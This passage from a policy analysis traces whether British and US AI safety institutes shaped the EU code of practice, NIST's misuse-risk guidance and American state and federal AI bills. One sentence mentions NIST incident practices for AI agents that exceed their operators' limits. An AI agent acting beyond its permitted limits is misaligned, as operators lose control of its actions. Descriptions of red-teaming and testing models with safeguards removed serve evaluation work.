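The evidence is stronger for indirect influence, through people who had worked on the British AI safety institute. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of the working group on technical safeguards, had helped set up the institute while advising Britain's technology secretary. Alexander Zacherl, a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, had been on its early team. Both were among the nine chairs and vice-chairs who put their names to the final safety chapter.

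Zacherl's position matters more for testing, because the rules on model evaluations fell mainly to the risk assessment group. Someone who had worked with an institute's testers would know how easily a short deadline or limited access can spoil a result. He could have brought that knowledge to the code without citing anything, which is how influence usually works on the indirect view. The detailed requirements on staffing, debugging time and computing budgets read as though someone with practical experience wrote them. But METR and companies' own testing teams had the same experience, and Zacherl had previously worked at Google DeepMind, so the text alone doesn't show which job informed a given clause.

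Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the group on technical safeguards, also chaired the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks whose secretariat was in the British institute. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of the safeguards group, was the lead writer of the report's interim version. In December 2024 the chairs listed the interim report among the international documents they used to decide which risks were widely enough recognised to include. This is documented use of work the British institute supported. However, two of the people who cited the report had led the work on it, so the citation is weak evidence of whether it would have persuaded drafters with no connection to it.

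The AI Office selected all of these people, and it could have found technical expertise without any institute. Universities and research organisations supplied most of the other chairs and vice-chairs. Showing that the two former institute people made a difference would require working-group minutes, or successive versions of a clause with names attached. The published drafts do not identify who proposed what.

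### The case for company influence

A rival explanation is that developers shaped the code more than any institute did. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that large AI companies had better access to the drafters than civil society did. The chairs listed workshops for developers as part of the process.

The best evidence for this account is in the second draft, where the chairs added notes explaining their changes. Developers had worried that sending a safety report to the AI Office before release would become a system of prior approval. The chairs responded by making the report due when the model went on the market. The final chapter also lets a company acting in good faith send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

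Developers also objected to strict requirements for outside testing, partly because there were few qualified testers, while other groups wanted mandatory tests before deployment. The chairs responded by listing the cases in which a company would need an outside assessment, and clarified that the company need not follow the assessor's recommendations. They also deleted a rule that the report sent to the AI Office must match the one used inside the company. Some respondents had said the rule was onerous and might lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could study risks.

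These notes record that the drafters changed their approach in response to feedback. That is the strongest kind of evidence of influence, and there is nothing comparable for the institutes. The notes do not usually name respondents, so the chairs may have acted on an institute's comments, but the notes specifically mention developers several times.

Other changes fit the lobbying account less well, because companies seem unlikely to have lobbied for them. The December draft suggested letting outside researchers publish their findings after 60 days' notice. In the final chapter, a company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. Companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Companies may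 not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

The third draft no longer included the numerical targets. In it, the chairs said they had focused on simplifying the code and had sharpened its reporting requirements instead. Companies presumably welcomed the change, but that does not prove they caused it.

Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the December list of risks that every company had to assess, but not on the final list of four. Nothing in the drafts connects this change to the British government's decision to remove bias from its institute's scope, although that decision came between the two lists, in February 2025. Companies had their own reasons to prefer a shorter list, and the final chapter still gives discrimination as an example of the further risks they should consider.

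Company influence can mean either borrowing a company's safety policy or giving in to its objections. The chairs based the first draft partly on a review of existing best practice, and the code's central requirement, a written framework that links levels of risk to safeguards, resembles policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Borrowing such a policy can make a rule stricter for competitors that had none. If both kinds of influence are counted, companies are a much better documented source for the code than the institutes.

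### The AI Office as tester and enforcer

This result depends on counting the AI Office as a rule-maker, although the chairs named it in both early drafts as a possible tester of models before release. If we counted it as an institute, the code would seem to show strong institute influence, but that influence would only be a regulator's influence on its own rules.

The AI Office's position strengthened on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect. The Commission can now demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and require them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers already had duties under the Act before that date, but they did not face these penalties for neglecting them. A company that relies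 on the code can now face legal consequences if its evaluations are poor.

Institutes could have a role that does not depend on Measure 2.1, because the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It mentions the scientific panel, but the wording is broad enough to include others, perhaps people with institute experience. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, which is meant to make companies apply the code consistently and could agree on shared test methods.

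A more likely route is the code's repeated requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluations. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as what developers of these models accept among themselves, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond that. An institute can therefore raise the standard without any company's agreement if it develops a better test and the AI Office accepts it as state of the art. Under Measure 7.6, a company may also have to update its safety report on a model already on sale if a major improvement in evaluation methods materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

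## The US institute's draft guidance on misuse risk, and who used it

NIST AI 800-1 is the US institute's guidance for developers on how to stop people from using their models to cause serious harm. It was still a draft in spring 2026. There is good evidence that companies, researchers and other outsiders influenced the draft, but very little that it affected anyone else's rules. Although a detailed version had appeared before work on the EU code started, the code's rules on model evaluation cite no institute publication.

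President Biden mandated this work in an executive order of October 2023, which required the Commerce Secretary to set guidelines for red teaming "dual-use foundation models" and for assessing and managing their safety. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A national security memorandum of October 2024 also mandated the work and assigned it to the institute by name.

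NIST announced the first version of the guidance on 26 July 2024 and took comments until 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The institute published a much longer revision in January 2025.

### How a developer would use it

Both versions are voluntary and have seven objectives. For each objective, the institute suggests practices, along with records that a company could keep or publish to show what it did. The example below follows the January version, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and its appendix on cyberattacks. In it, a company is planning a model that might help criminals with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

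The company starts by identifying potential misuse (Objective 1). It forecasts the model's abilities by looking at similar models already in use. It then writes threat profiles, which describe who the attackers are, what steps an attack requires, which of those the model would make easier, and what harm would follow. Finally, it estimates the marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools.

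For a common crime like ransomware, NIST suggests starting from the harm it already causes. A model could increase that harm by letting each criminal attempt more attacks, by making attempts succeed more often, or by enabling more people to try. Put simply:

successful attacks = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate

In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes 20% of the time needed for an attack. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the same criminals can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If nothing else changes, the harm rises by 25%, which is the marginal risk. The real effect could be smaller, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because quicker attacks may attract more criminals.

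For rare disasters, the company would multiply the damage by the increase in probability. If an attack on a power grid would cause $10 billion in damage, and the model raised the yearly probability of one from 1% to 1.5% (these figures are invented), the marginal risk would be $50 million a year.

Next the company plans which safeguards each expected ability would require, and sets aside staff and time to build them (Objective 2). It also protects the model from unauthorised access where necessary (Objective 3), since a criminal who stole the model could run it without the company's safeguards. If the model's safety depends on keeping it secret and security is inadequate, the company should adjust or halt development.

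Under Objective 4, the company measures what the model can do and tests its safeguards before release. A common cyber test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Practice systems are simpler than real targets, so a high score doesn't prove that the model could carry out a real attack. If the model scores lower than models already on the market, that is some evidence that it adds little risk. Testers should give the model the tools a human expert would use and check whether its training data included the answers. A red team then tries to get round the safeguards, with at least as much information as a real attacker would have.

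The company uses these results to choose its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and decide how to release the model (Objective 5). If the model is good at finding software flaws, the company could give verified defenders access first, so they can fix some flaws before criminals find them. NIST cautions that many organisations are slow to install fixes and that some old systems can no longer receive them.

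After release, the company watches for misuse and prepares to respond (Objective 6). It also gives people a way to report problems, promises not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith, and pays rewards for flaws they find. Monitoring is difficult because a security researcher and a criminal may make the same request. Under Objective 7, the company publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, shares its methods with others in the industry and reports incidents of misuse.

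### The appendix on evaluations

The January version adds an appendix on choosing and interpreting tests. The institute sorts tests by their setting, which ranges from written questions to laboratory experiments, and by how testers grade the results, whether the model works alone or helps a person, and how closely the task resembles the misuse.

What a test result can prove depends on how closely the task resembles the misuse. Finding security flaws in a large commercial program is much harder than finding them in short snippets of code, so a model's failure on the snippets is good evidence that it is not dangerous in this respect. Success would prove much less, and the company would need a more realistic test. NIST therefore suggests running cheap tests first, and more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. The most informative tests include uplift studies, which measure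 how well people perform a task with the model's help.

This appendix is probably the easiest part of the guidance for a rule-maker to reuse. For example, a regulator could require an uplift study before a company releases a model that has done well on simpler biology tests. But the institute based the appendix on the current state of the field, so such a rule could draw on the same existing work rather than on the appendix.

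### What changed between the drafts

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the first version, was stricter in several places.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to expected abilities, considering costs, benefits and the organisation's tolerance for risk |
| Release | Release only where misuse risk is adequately managed; otherwise consider changing, delaying or cancelling | If the risk cannot be adequately managed, decide whether to change or delay the release |
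| When safeguards are not enough | Perhaps do not develop the model at all | Perhaps delay its development |
| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Treat independence as one factor in choosing the team |
| Sharing information | Inform independent recipients who can expose failings publicly | Inform other developers and companies that use the model, to advance safety research |
| Reporting problems | Protect employees and contractors who report them | Also handle concerns from the public |

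Most of these changes gave developers more freedom. The institute made them before Donald Trump took office, so his government did not order them, although officials finished the revision knowing he had won the election.

The institute emphasised other changes when it released the revision. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists five main updates:

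- the appendix on evaluations
- two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse
- more emphasis on marginal risk
- advice better suited to open models, whose weights anyone can download
- advice for others who handle models, such as cloud companies and app stores

The announcement credits comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, but does not link any change to a particular respondent.

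The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that promotes open AI, submitted a detailed response in September 2024. It later wrote that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". This is the Alliance's own claim, but it is plausible, since the institute had asked for comments to help it revise the text and did add advice for open models.

Other requests match the revision only in part. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* for objectives that followed a model's life from before training to after an incident. The US institute kept its seven objectives in the same order, but moved the forecast of a model's abilities to the start of Objective 1 and added a diagram that places each objective in the life cycle. It adapted the diagram from an OECD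 publication, so the request may have prompted the change without supplying its content.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, wanted the institute to cover misuse that spreads through networks of AI systems and to add a way to report incidents after release (*Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, 2024). The July version already recommended reporting misuse to incident databases. In January the institute extended companies' internal reporting procedures to the public, a small step towards what the centre wanted. The cyber appendix discusses AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack, but not misuse that spreads from one agent to another.

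Trade groups also responded. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, called the July version "an important first step" and praised its account of how hard misuse risk is to measure. The January version expands that account.

NIST said it revised the text after reading comments, so it is documented that respondents as a group influenced the institute. It is much harder to tell whose comments led to the changes. Companies had also influenced the guidance before anyone commented. NIST cited the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller AI developer, alongside its advice to list threat profiles.

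### Still a draft

Trump took office on 20 January 2025, five days after the revision came out, and revoked Biden's order the same day. That order had originally mandated the guidance and supplied its definition of a dual-use foundation model. The institute could still have finished the work, because it also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which a president can't revoke.

NIST kept the consultation open, updating its announcement on 4 February without changing the March deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025) submitted four of its own studies on 14 March, the day before comments closed. The public record ends at that deadline. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, a policy tracker's timeline, had no later entry. In March 2026, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the web page where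 the institute lists its guidance, still described the document as a second public draft, used the institute's old name and invited comments by a date that had passed a year earlier.

The guidance therefore seems to have stalled without being formally withdrawn. An unattended web page is weak evidence that anyone was still working on the guidance. A final version also looks unlikely soon, because the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

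NIST has given no public reason for the delay. The institute's renaming in June 2025 does not explain it, because the priorities Lutnick set for the renamed institute match the two long appendices on particular risks. If the new government objected to anything, it may have been the advice on when a company should delay a model, but this is a guess.

### What the institute wrote next

In January 2026 the institute published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations. In these evaluations, a computer runs a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The intended readers are mainly technical staff who evaluate models.

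NIST AI 800-2 covers some of the tests in Objective 4 of the earlier guidance, 800-1, but gives no comparable advice on delaying a release, protecting a model from theft or publishing safety reports. A company could follow all of 800-2 and still release a dangerous model. The narrower scope has advantages, because test methods are less controversial than release decisions and apply to far more models. NIST also hopes that better evaluations will inform purchasing decisions.

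It will be harder to trace who influenced this draft. The institute took comments until 31 March 2026 but said it did not plan to publish them. A member of the public might be able to obtain them through a records request.

In February 2026 the institute and another part of NIST released a more technical paper, NIST AI 800-3. NIST's *New Report* presents it as a way to make benchmark results more statistically sound. A benchmark score shows how a model did on one set of questions, but users often want to know how it would do on similar questions it has not seen. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, using a statistical model that can also estimate how difficult each question is. The method correctly estimated accuracy across similar questions, and measured the uncertainty of those estimates more efficiently than simpler methods. The paper is research on measurement and gives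 no advice on what to do about a dangerous result.

The institute's work on agents also dealt with a different subject from 800-1, which covered only deliberate misuse and excluded accidental harm. The ten incident practices of October 2026 concern agents that exceed their operators' limits. ExecutiveGov reports that the institute based them partly on its own experience of testing advanced models.

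MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a new part of its main incident-response guide, covering harm from misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Objective 6 of 800-1 already has advice on planning for misuse and rehearsing the response. If NIST adopted that advice, it would reach final guidance through the institute's parent agency, which would be internal reuse rather than influence on an outside rule-maker.

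### Who has used it

The clearest outside citation is of the later guidance, NIST AI 800-2. In July 2026 the International Network, now known as NAAIMES, published a document on best practice in evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). It refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 for more on testing agents, including how to set up the software around a model and the closed environment in which it runs. It also recommends a METR protocol for the same purpose.

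This is only a mention. The US institute also belongs to the network, so the citation is better evidence that institutes read one another's work than that they influence rule-makers.

Most of the evidence on company safety frameworks suggests that they influenced the institute's guidance rather than the reverse. The institute cited four existing frameworks in 2024, so their original versions cannot have borrowed from its guidance. Developers have since revised their policies, and a newer version might cite 800-1, as might another government's guidance or a contract. Establishing that nobody used it would require a systematic search of all three.

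The guidance's ideas might also appear in testing agreements. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that let the institute test models before release. She adds that developers frequently supply models with fewer safeguards or none, and the January version of 800-1 recommends considering tests both with and without safeguards. This resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because testers have an obvious reason to want such models whatever the guidance says. The institute is also a party to the agreements, so if they cited the guidance, it would partly be using its own work.

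Edwards also describes a partnership on AI evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. If that agency required suppliers to follow the institute's test methods, that would be documented uptake. The later guidance on benchmarks would suit such a requirement better than 800-1 would.

Any resemblance between 800-1 and the EU code may come from shared sources. In both versions of 800-1, the institute cited the RAND report, the paper by Casper and colleagues, and METR's work on improving a model's performance after training.

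Draft status only partly limits 800-1's influence, because a final version would also have been voluntary and a company can follow good advice in a draft. Drafts can also spread terms such as "marginal risk" and give later authors wording to copy. Companies and researchers set out their objections in the US institute's two rounds of comments, and this probably taught its staff something even if no final text ever appears.

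But a draft is a poor basis for a binding rule. A legislator who had written the July 2024 guidance into a bill would have relied on risk thresholds that the institute removed six months later. A purchasing office has similar reasons to wait for a final text, since a supplier could reasonably ask which version it had to follow. For American lawmakers who wanted to cite a NIST document, the older AI Risk Management Framework was a safer choice.

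## What American statutes and bills take from the institute

American legislators who cite NIST mostly cite its AI Risk Management Framework, which is older than the US institute. The main exception is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most advanced models, which named the institute in four places, but the governor vetoed the bill. The California law that followed refers only to standards in general. Bills in Congress have also named the institute, but mainly to fund it and assign it tasks.

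| Measure | What it refers to | Legal effect | Evidence of institute influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Guidance from the US institute and NIST | Developers would have had to consider it, and state audit rules would have had to be consistent with it | Mention |
| SB 1047 veto message, 2024 | Institute guidance still in preparation | None | Mention |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Unnamed national and international standards | Large developers must describe their approach to such standards | None |
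| California SB 813, 2026 | Unnamed standards from government agencies and others | A state agency must consider them when it sets criteria for auditors | None |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Standards in general, after amendments modelled on SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | None |
| Illinois SB 315, passed 2026 | Generally accepted auditing standards | Auditors must follow them in a yearly audit | None |
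| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | NIST's framework or an equivalent | Following it forms part of a legal defence | None; uptake of older NIST work |
| Texas HB 149, 2025 | A NIST supplement to the framework, or an equivalent | Following it forms part of a legal defence | None; uptake of NIST work |
| Great American AI Act, draft of 2026 | The institute itself | Would give it a legal basis and let it license auditors | Mandate |

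### SB 1047 and its veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months after the US government announced its institute. His office noted in its press release that NIST was launching a consortium around the institute the same day. The bill's main duties can't have come from the institute's guidance on misuse, because the institute didn't publish the first draft of that guidance until July.

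The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), mainly covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, assess each model before release and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. In meeting these duties, they would have had to "consider industry best practices and applicable guidance" from the institute, NIST, a state agency and other reputable standard-setters. Companies that ran very large computing clusters would have had a similar duty.

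A duty to consider guidance is light, because a developer could have read the institute's advice, rejected it for stated reasons and still complied. The bill's factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care included how its safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, but not whether it had followed institute guidance. Other companies' practice would therefore probably have mattered more in court than the institute's guidance.

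Two other clauses went further. The state's Government Operations Agency was to issue binding rules for auditors by January 2027 and update them every year, and these had to be "at a minimum" consistent with guidance from the institute and NIST. The same condition applied to the agency's own guidance for developers. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore have gained legal force in California. If the institute had advised auditors to check how a model behaves with its safeguards removed, for example, the state's rules could not have contradicted that advice, and an auditor who recklessly broke the rules would have faced a civil penalty.

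Legislators seem to have added the institute to the bill late. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version described a definition of "covered guidance" that included guidance from NIST and from a planned state Frontier Model Division. The bill later named the institute as well, but its text includes no reason for the change.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He accepted that California might have to act without Congress, provided that it relied on "empirical evidence and science".

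He then cited the institute, which he said was "developing guidance on national security risks, informed by evidence-based approaches". He also mentioned state agencies' studies of AI's risks to California's infrastructure, and called these "just a few examples" of expert work under way.

Newsom never said that California should wait for the institute's guidance, but his message comes close. He contrasted careful work in progress with a bill that he thought lacked an empirical basis, and a reader could fairly take that as a plea for patience. His main objections did not depend on the institute, however, so the message is a mention of it, and quite possibly a symbolic use of it to support a decision he had reached on other grounds.

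Sceptics worry that an institute can delay regulation. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is also the best American example of this, although the evidence is thin. The bill would have tied California's rules to the guidance that Newsom praised, NIST AI 800-1, which was still a draft a year and a half later.

### What California enacted instead

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, the first being how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

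This clause names no institute or standard, so a company could satisfy it by discussing an ISO standard or the NIST framework. However, a large developer must also comply with its own published framework, and the Act provides for civil penalties. If a company promised in that framework to follow the institute's testing guidance, California could enforce the promise. The evidence that the company had adopted the guidance would then be in its framework, not in the statute.

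SB 53 could also give federal guidance a role in incident reporting. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but if it then fails to meet that standard, it violates California law.

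An institute publication could qualify. The incident practices that the US institute and two security agencies issued in October 2026 could do so, but only if they set reporting standards as demanding as California's and the state office adopts a regulation designating them.

In the Act's findings, the legislature credited the industry, writing that major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". The law requires large developers to create, use and publish such frameworks. The industry's influence is therefore supported by both matching text and a citation from the drafters, a combination that is missing for the institute. The findings also credit an expert report on frontier AI policy that Newsom had commissioned.

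There is no record of why the institute, named in SB 1047, does not appear in SB 53. One plausible reason is that its name had become unreliable, since Lutnick changed it in June 2025 while legislators were still working on SB 53. A simpler explanation is that SB 1047's strongest references to the institute governed audit rules that a state agency would write, and SB 53 has no such rules. An early version of SB 53 required a yearly outside audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, but the final Act does not.

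Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to SB 53's lack of rule-making in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It wanted any federal law to let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results. Under such a law, an agency could turn an institute's test method into a requirement. SB 53 provides only for a yearly review of its definitions by California's Department of Technology, starting by January 2027. The department must consider thresholds in federal guidance and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

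California took up the auditing of AI again in 2026. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, which deals with expert auditors called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must decide by January 2028 what qualifies an auditor for the special designation. It must "identify and consider" existing standards and guidelines from government agencies, standards bodies, AI companies, auditors and independent experts. The law doesn't mention NIST or the institute, though it directs the agency to consult relevant federal bodies as appropriate.

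The legal effect is modest. No company has to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's check of the system against a standard identified under the law is relevant but does not settle the case. An earlier version would have given such standards much more weight. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, though the other side could have rebutted the presumption.

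AB 1405 requires the state to open the register by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits the bill covers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the bill sets rules on auditors' independence and conflicts of interest, and exempts licensed accountants from some of them if they meet certain conditions. The bill seems to draw on accountancy more than on anything an AI safety institute does.

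Still, the agency will need technical standards. In opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked comprehensive standards. The US institute's draft on benchmark evaluations covers a small part of what is missing. California might use the draft, but neither law requires the agency to.

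### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, that version required developers to have reasonable safety protocols and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amendments replaced much of New York's text with California's, which has a clause on standards but does not name a body in it. The Act takes effect in January 2027. Its history is good evidence that one state influenced another, but it provides no evidence that the institute had any influence.

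The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and by the start of July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as largely a copy of SB 53 with an audit added. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor the necessary materials and publish a summary of the findings. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law and how strong its internal controls are.

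Auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where it refers to an established set of rules. AI auditing has no such set yet, so auditors will have some freedom to interpret the phrase. An auditor judging a company's model tests might well consult institute guidance, though the clause the committee quotes does not mention any.

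### Where states did borrow from NIST

Colorado and Texas give NIST documents a more definite role. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covers AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. A company accused of breaking it can defend itself by showing that it found and fixed the violation and otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an ISO standard or an equivalent. Legislators later postponed the Act.

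HB 149, the Texas law of 2025, has a similar defence. One way to qualify is to discover a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The profile is a supplement that applies NIST's framework to systems that produce text or images.

These clauses give a company a reason to follow a document's recommendations, because doing so may help it win a case. They also refer to texts that existed when the legislators voted. The clauses are documented uptake, but the credit belongs to NIST rather than the institute. Although the institute was running by the time the profile came out in July 2024, NIST issued the profile as a companion to the older framework. Institute staff may have helped with it, but that would not make it an institute publication.

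The Colorado and Texas laws deal largely with discrimination and other harms from everyday uses of AI. The institute's guidance on weapons and cyberattacks would have done little to help a bank check its lending software. The laws are therefore not evidence that legislators compared the two bodies' work and preferred the framework.

### Congress and the institute's legal basis

The US institute exists by executive decision and has no statute to protect it. In 2024, a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorised the institute, and a House committee approved a bill for a similar centre under another name. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

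The most ambitious attempt came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), the institute would develop voluntary standards for AI models, study national security risks and monitor foreign competitors. Roll Call reported that it would also evaluate American and foreign systems and receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Its authority would end three years after the law passed.

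The draft would also have moved the institute closer to regulation. Large developers would have to hire independent verification organisations twice a year to check whether they were complying and whether their safety measures were adequate. The institute would license these organisations, set their standards of practice and review their results. It could suspend a licence for misconduct and refer possible violations to the Attorney General.

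In return, the draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already faced considerable criticism for this idea.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, it would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessments by licensed verification organisations. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The institute, which is part of the Commerce Department, could provide test results as evidence for such an order, but the Secretary would make the decision.

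The bill's effect on state law is not settled. As introduced, it would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would leave in place state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text was still not public ten days later.

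If Congress blocked new state rules on audits, federal standards would be the main way for the institute's methods to become binding. If it set only a federal minimum, California and Illinois could keep developing their own rules and decide whether to draw on the institute's work.

Either version will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported in late November that Obernolte hoped to pass the summer's bill before that date. The bill it described would establish the institute with $100 million a year, which matches the June draft. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought the new majority's approach to AI was still unclear and that states might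 move faster.

The June draft names the institute repeatedly because it would give the institute a mandate, but the duties it would place on developers have other visible sources. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from a privacy professionals' association, describes the draft's audits as an expansion of the Illinois requirement. The safety frameworks that developers would have to publish resemble those in SB 53, which California's legislature had traced to company practice.

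The institute may still have had some influence on the draft. Nextgov presents the draft as building on the government's existing efforts to test models in partnership with companies. Legislators may have decided to make that testing permanent because they thought it was working. That would be conceptual use of the institute's experience, and statements in hearings or committee reports could provide evidence of it. The sponsors may instead have needed a federal office to license auditors and chosen this one because it already existed.

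If Congress passed the draft, the institute would be partly a regulator, because it would license auditors and could suspend them. Auditors who followed its standards would be obeying the body that controlled their licences, so their compliance would be weak evidence that its work was persuasive.

### Does a reference to future guidance count?

SB 1047 is hard to classify because its drafters gave weight to guidance that the institute had mostly not yet written. This is arguably already influence, perhaps of an unusually strong kind. If Newsom had signed the bill, NIST officials could have limited what California required of auditors by publishing a document, without another vote by the state legislature. Companies would then have had more reason to comment on the institute's drafts. Legislators who were willing to give the institute this role presumably saw some value in its judgement.

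The clause in SB 1047 that names the institute took nothing from the institute's work. When the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, the institute's guidance on misuse was a month-old draft, still open for comment. Developers would have had the same duties if the bill had named another expert body instead. By contrast, if Colorado's law named another body's framework instead of NIST's, a company would have to follow a different document to use the defence.

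The two kinds of reference can overlap. The Colorado and Texas laws refer to the latest version of a NIST document, so they adopt an existing text along with any revisions. But a court could apply those clauses even if NIST published nothing more, whereas SB 1047's references to the institute would have had little content without new guidance.

Such guidance may also change in ways that legislators didn't expect, as the institute's did when it dropped its risk thresholds. From 2025 the institute answered to a government that wanted less regulation, and California's audit rules would still have had to be consistent with whatever guidance it issued.

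The reply is more convincing as a measure of influence so far. A reference to future guidance shows that legislators trusted the institute, or at least found its name useful, and it gives officials a way to adopt the institute's work, which they may later use. The reference becomes uptake when an official does so. In California that could happen if the Office of Emergency Services designates an institute document for incident reports, or if the Government Operations Agency adopts institute test methods in its criteria for auditors. SB 813 requires the agency to publish those criteria and to report its working groups' findings to the legislature, so there should be a record of what it used.

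## The British AI bill that was promised and the amendments of 2026

Labour promised a law on the most advanced AI before it won the 2024 election, but Britain still has none. In 2026 MPs and peers proposed several substitutes, some of which would have given the AI Security Institute new powers. Their backers mainly cited accidents at AI companies and the institute's weak legal position, and relied less on what its testers had found.

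### What ministers promised

Labour's June 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The institute was then about seven months old, so its test results probably did not prompt the pledge. In July the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, repeated the aim, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that the bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body.

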